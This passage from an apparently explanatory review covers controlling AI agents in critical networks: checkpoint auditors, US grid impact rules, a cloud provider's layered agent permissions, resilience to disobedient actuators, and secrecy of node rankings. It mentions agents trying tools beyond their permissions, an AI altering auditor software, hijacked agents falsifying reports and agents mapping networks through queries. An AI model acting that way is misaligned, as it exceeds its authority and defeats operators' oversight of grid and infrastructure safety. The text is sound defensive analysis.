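The next paper, *A Cyber-Physical Systems-Based Checkpoint Model for Structural Controllability* (Alcaraz and Lopez, 2018), moves from permissions to monitoring. It uses some of the driver nodes as auditors. Every node regularly compares its connections with a stored list and sends its neighbours a warning if they have changed unexpectedly. The warning spreads until it reaches an auditor, which checks whether the suspect nodes are still reachable, starts repairs if necessary and alerts the human operators.

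Auditors in simulated networks of up to 900 nodes detected deliberate changes with an accuracy of about 90% or more in most cases, and accidental faults with an accuracy of 70% to 100%. Alcaraz and Lopez assume that the auditors are trustworthy, which would no longer hold if an AI agent could alter an auditor's software. They choose auditors from the driver nodes with the most links, because most control traffic passes through hubs. A list of driver nodes found with a maximum matching would often omit those hubs.

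### Official rules and lists

Regulators usually decide what to protect based on potential harm. For example, companies that run the main US power grid must classify their computer systems as low, medium or high impact, according to the harm that losing or misusing each system could cause, and higher categories have stricter security requirements. The US energy regulator, FERC (2026), approved a new version of this rule in March.

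For some control centres, the rule adds up points for each transmission line the centre monitors and controls, based on the line's voltage. A total of 6,000 separates medium impact from low. The rule makes an exception for local systems that mainly supply their own customers and pass little power on to others. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the standards, tested the threshold on 22 companies with totals above and below it. In a range of power-flow scenarios, it found that none of them affected the wider grid enough to justify the medium category.

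This score is crude, but unlike driver status, it measures how much equipment somebody at the control centre could affect. FERC also approved a clearer definition of a control centre. A company that owns transmission lines now has one if it can control equipment remotely at two or more sites, whether or not it has formal authority to do so. The difference between capability and authority matters for AI agents too, because an agent's accounts may let it do more than its instructions allow.

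Classifying systems one at a time can miss the harm that several minor ones could cause together. A former acting chairman of FERC told Utility Dive that the vast majority of US grid assets count as low impact. Utility Dive also reports that NERC warned in a 2019 assessment that a coordinated attack on several low-impact assets could affect a whole interconnection, a large region whose generators all run in step.

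In another March 2026 decision, FERC approved extra protection against this risk. Companies will have to authenticate remote users of low-impact systems, protect login information in transit and detect malicious communications. This raises the minimum protection for all low-impact systems, so nobody has to work out which combinations are dangerous.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, publishes a list of globally important banks each year. The scores behind the list cover a bank's size, its connections with other institutions, how easily others could replace it, its complexity and its business across borders. European supervisors also designate some technology suppliers as critical, based partly on how many financial institutions depend on them and how hard it would be to switch suppliers.

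Many institutions may run the same company's software, a problem that a map of banks misses but lists of suppliers address. Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 about relying on a handful of cloud companies, and say that several large outages have since demonstrated the risk. But these lists apply to whole companies, so a bank's place on one doesn't determine what an AI agent inside the bank is allowed to do.

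Government guidance on industrial control systems comes closer to addressing that question. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published joint principles for using AI in these systems. They want people to remain responsible for safety and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also prefer that operators send data out of a control system rather than give an AI tool a permanent connection into it. An operator can follow this advice without knowing which nodes could steer the network.

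### Permissions for agents in a cloud network

The most detailed published example for AI agents comes from cloud computing. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts the access of more than 20 agents that help run networks across hundreds of data centres at a major cloud provider. Malik and colleagues work at Microsoft and built the system, so the results are self-reported.

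Each agent acts on behalf of a person and can never do more than that person is allowed to do. It also has limits of its own, which the system checks at five levels:

1. Whether the agent may use the platform at all.
2. Whether it may use a particular tool.
3. Whether it may use a particular function of that tool.
4. Whether the values it has entered are acceptable, such as the name of a data centre.
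5. Whether the circumstances are right. For example, a rule may allow an action only during an incident and on at most ten devices.

The system refuses anything the rules don't allow. The limit on the number of devices matters for control because one signal may have to enter many nodes to steer a network.

Agents can write to monitoring and office systems, subject to these rules, but they can only read from the core platform and the network devices. To change a device, an agent has to use a playbook, a fixed series of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

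Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes. The system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permissions because they hallucinated abilities they lacked, so strict limits are useful even when nobody is attacking.

The result is encouraging evidence that the rules held, but it doesn't show that they were the right rules. A harmful change that the rules permitted wouldn't count as unauthorised, and an attempt that nobody detected wouldn't be among the 47. An agent that chooses which playbook to run, and when, still has some influence over the devices. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of one agent relying on another's output, because their rules treat each agent separately.

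This system sets permissions based on whether the requester is a person, an agent or a fixed program, and on how sensitive the service is. It doesn't calculate which devices could steer the network.

### What controllability could add

The analysis could help operators find nodes that look unimportant but would give an agent control over others. In the chain 1→2→3, suppose that only node 3 serves customers, and that it can keep running for a while if the others stop. Node 3 ranks first by the immediate harm from losing it, but node 1 ranks first by control centrality, because an agent there can steer node 3 through node 2. This difference would give an operator a reason to look again at node 1.

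But simpler methods may find the same nodes. An operator who followed the arrows from node 1 would reach node 3, and a careful study of misuse would also cover what an agent at node 1 could do at node 3.

An operator could also use the analysis to check combined permissions, by comparing how many dimensions of the state an agent can steer before and after it receives a new permission. If the number rises, the agent can produce combinations of values that it couldn't produce before, even if the new permission looks harmless by itself.

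This check can miss the combinations of permissions that matter most. In the reversed star 2→1 and 3→1, suppose node 1 is safe up to a value of 10, and an agent at either outer node can raise it by at most 6. An agent with access to one outer node can't make node 1 unsafe, but an agent with access to both can raise it to 12. Structural controllability sets no limit on inputs, so under this method either outer node is enough to bring node 1 to any value. The second permission therefore appears to add nothing to the agent's power over node 1, even though it lets the agent push node 1 past its safe limit.

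The analysis could also make a system less safe if an operator used it to decide where to relax the rules. Suppose a supervisor node sends one link to a hub, and the hub sends links to 1,000 devices with no self-dynamics. Full control takes 1,000 signals, one at the supervisor and one at each of 999 devices. The hub is in none of the smallest driver sets, while each device is in 99.9% of them. An operator who guarded only the driver nodes would restrict agents at every device and leave the hub open, even though the hub influences every device.

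Restricting all those devices would also stop agents from doing useful work where they can do little harm. The analysis may justify examining flagged nodes more closely, but it doesn't justify relaxing the rules for the rest.

### When an agent's actuators stop obeying

Controllability describes what an agent could do if nobody else intervened. In practice, other people and machines would respond, so it is also worth asking whether they could keep the system on course if one node's actuators stopped obeying. Bouvier, Nandanoori and Ornik (2023), in *Losing Control of your Network?*, study this question for linear networks. They divide the inputs into two groups:

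dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Cw

Here u contains the inputs the operator still controls, and w contains those it no longer controls. Every input must stay between −1 and 1. The operator must be able to succeed whatever values the inputs in w take.

Suppose a room has three identical units, each of which can heat or cool with a strength of up to 1. If one unit stops following commands, the other two can cancel whatever it does and still have a strength of 1 left to bring the room to the right temperature. If two stop, the third is too weak to cancel them both.

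How much an agent's power over a node matters therefore depends on what other people and systems could do to counteract it. Shared software makes this harder to judge. If three agents control one unit each, the room can cope with the failure of any one of them, but if all three run on the same model and fail together, nobody is left to respond.

Losing control of one node doesn't have to destabilise the others. In an example with three nodes, each node returns to rest at a rate of 1, and every two nodes influence each other with a strength of 0.3. At the faulty node, the disobedient actuator has a strength of 2 and the obedient one a strength of 1. The other two nodes each have an actuator with a strength of 2.

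If the disobedient actuator pushes upwards as hard as it can, the faulty node settles at 1 once the two healthy nodes are at rest. The faulty node then pushes each healthy node with a strength of 0.3, which they can easily cancel. When Bouvier and colleagues removed the actuator from one of the healthy nodes, the operator could no longer bring both back to rest, but could still keep them within limits.

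For larger networks, their guarantee depends partly on this condition:

γγ_N < αα_N

The left side is the strength of the faulty node's effect on the rest of the network times the strength of the rest's effect on it. The right side is the product of the rates at which the two parts settle down. In the three-node example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.7, so the network passes.

A small simulated grid with four generators barely passed the stability test, with 0.0399 on the left side of the inequality and 0.0401 on the right. The generator outside the operator's control missed its target voltage, and its neighbour missed by much less, but the other two were unaffected. A standard 39-node test grid failed after the operator lost control of one generator, with about 63,000 on the left side and about 0.006 on the right. The calculation uses worst-case estimates, so the grid could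 still remain stable even though the method can't guarantee it.

The same approach can measure how much delay a disobedient actuator causes. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022) gives the example of a disgruntled worker who takes over the central heating and cooling unit in a three-room building. The rooms can then take up to 4.7 times as long to reach their target temperature. Losing a weaker device causes less delay, partly because the central unit acts directly on all three rooms. The calculation reflects both an actuator's strength and its connections, whereas driver status does not depend on strength.

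Bouvier and colleagues use a theorem by Sontag which implies that limited inputs can't bring a linear network to every possible state if any part of it returns to rest on its own. An agent with limited inputs therefore couldn't fully control such a network, in the sense of reaching every state, even with access to every node. But it could still cause serious harm, because the states it can reach may include dangerous ones.

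Resilience theory needs much more information than structural controllability does, including the strengths of the links and actuators. Bouvier and colleagues also assume that the operator always knows what the disobedient actuators are doing, because each one has sensors. They report very similar conditions for resilience when the operator responds after a constant delay. However, a hijacked agent might falsify its reports, so the operator would need sensors that the agent can't alter. The existing proofs also work only for linear systems.

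### Keeping the results secret

A list of the nodes with the most leverage would help attackers as well as defenders. US rules already restrict some such information. FERC's category of critical energy infrastructure information includes specific engineering details and vulnerabilities that could help someone plan an attack, but not a facility's general location. The government doesn't have to release this information under freedom-of-information law, but FERC can share it with people who have a legitimate need for it and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

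A ranking of nodes in a real US grid would probably qualify if a company submitted it to FERC. But the rules cover information that federal agencies produce or receive, so they wouldn't stop a researcher from calculating a ranking from public data and publishing it.

A dispute in 2010 shows how such work can cause alarm. A US defence analyst told a congressional committee that researchers at a Chinese university had published a paper on how to attack part of the US grid. One of the researchers told the New York Times that he wanted to make grids safer. Independent scientists who read the paper told the newspaper that it was an ordinary technical exercise that nobody could use to bring down a grid. The study by Hines and colleagues from the same year gives some support to that view, since measures based on wiring predicted simulated blackouts poorly.

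An inaccurate ranking could still draw attackers to a real site or lead an operator to guard the wrong one. Hines and colleagues avoided the first problem by removing locations from their data.

Keeping the list of driver nodes secret also offers little protection unless the wiring diagram is secret too, because anyone with the diagram can quickly find a set of driver nodes on an ordinary computer. Alcaraz and Lopez assume that an attacker may already know both the network's structure and its driver nodes, which is a sensible assumption when designing a defence.

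Some AI agents may do this analysis themselves, which further complicates restricting their access. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that US energy officials use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. An AI system that does this work needs sensitive information even if it can't send commands.

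An agent may also be able to build a map of the network from ordinary queries. Malik and colleagues warn that an agent with permission to look up devices could list the whole network unless the rules limit which devices it can ask about. So an operator who keeps the map secret from outsiders must also decide which agents can read it, and whether any of those agents should be able to send commands.
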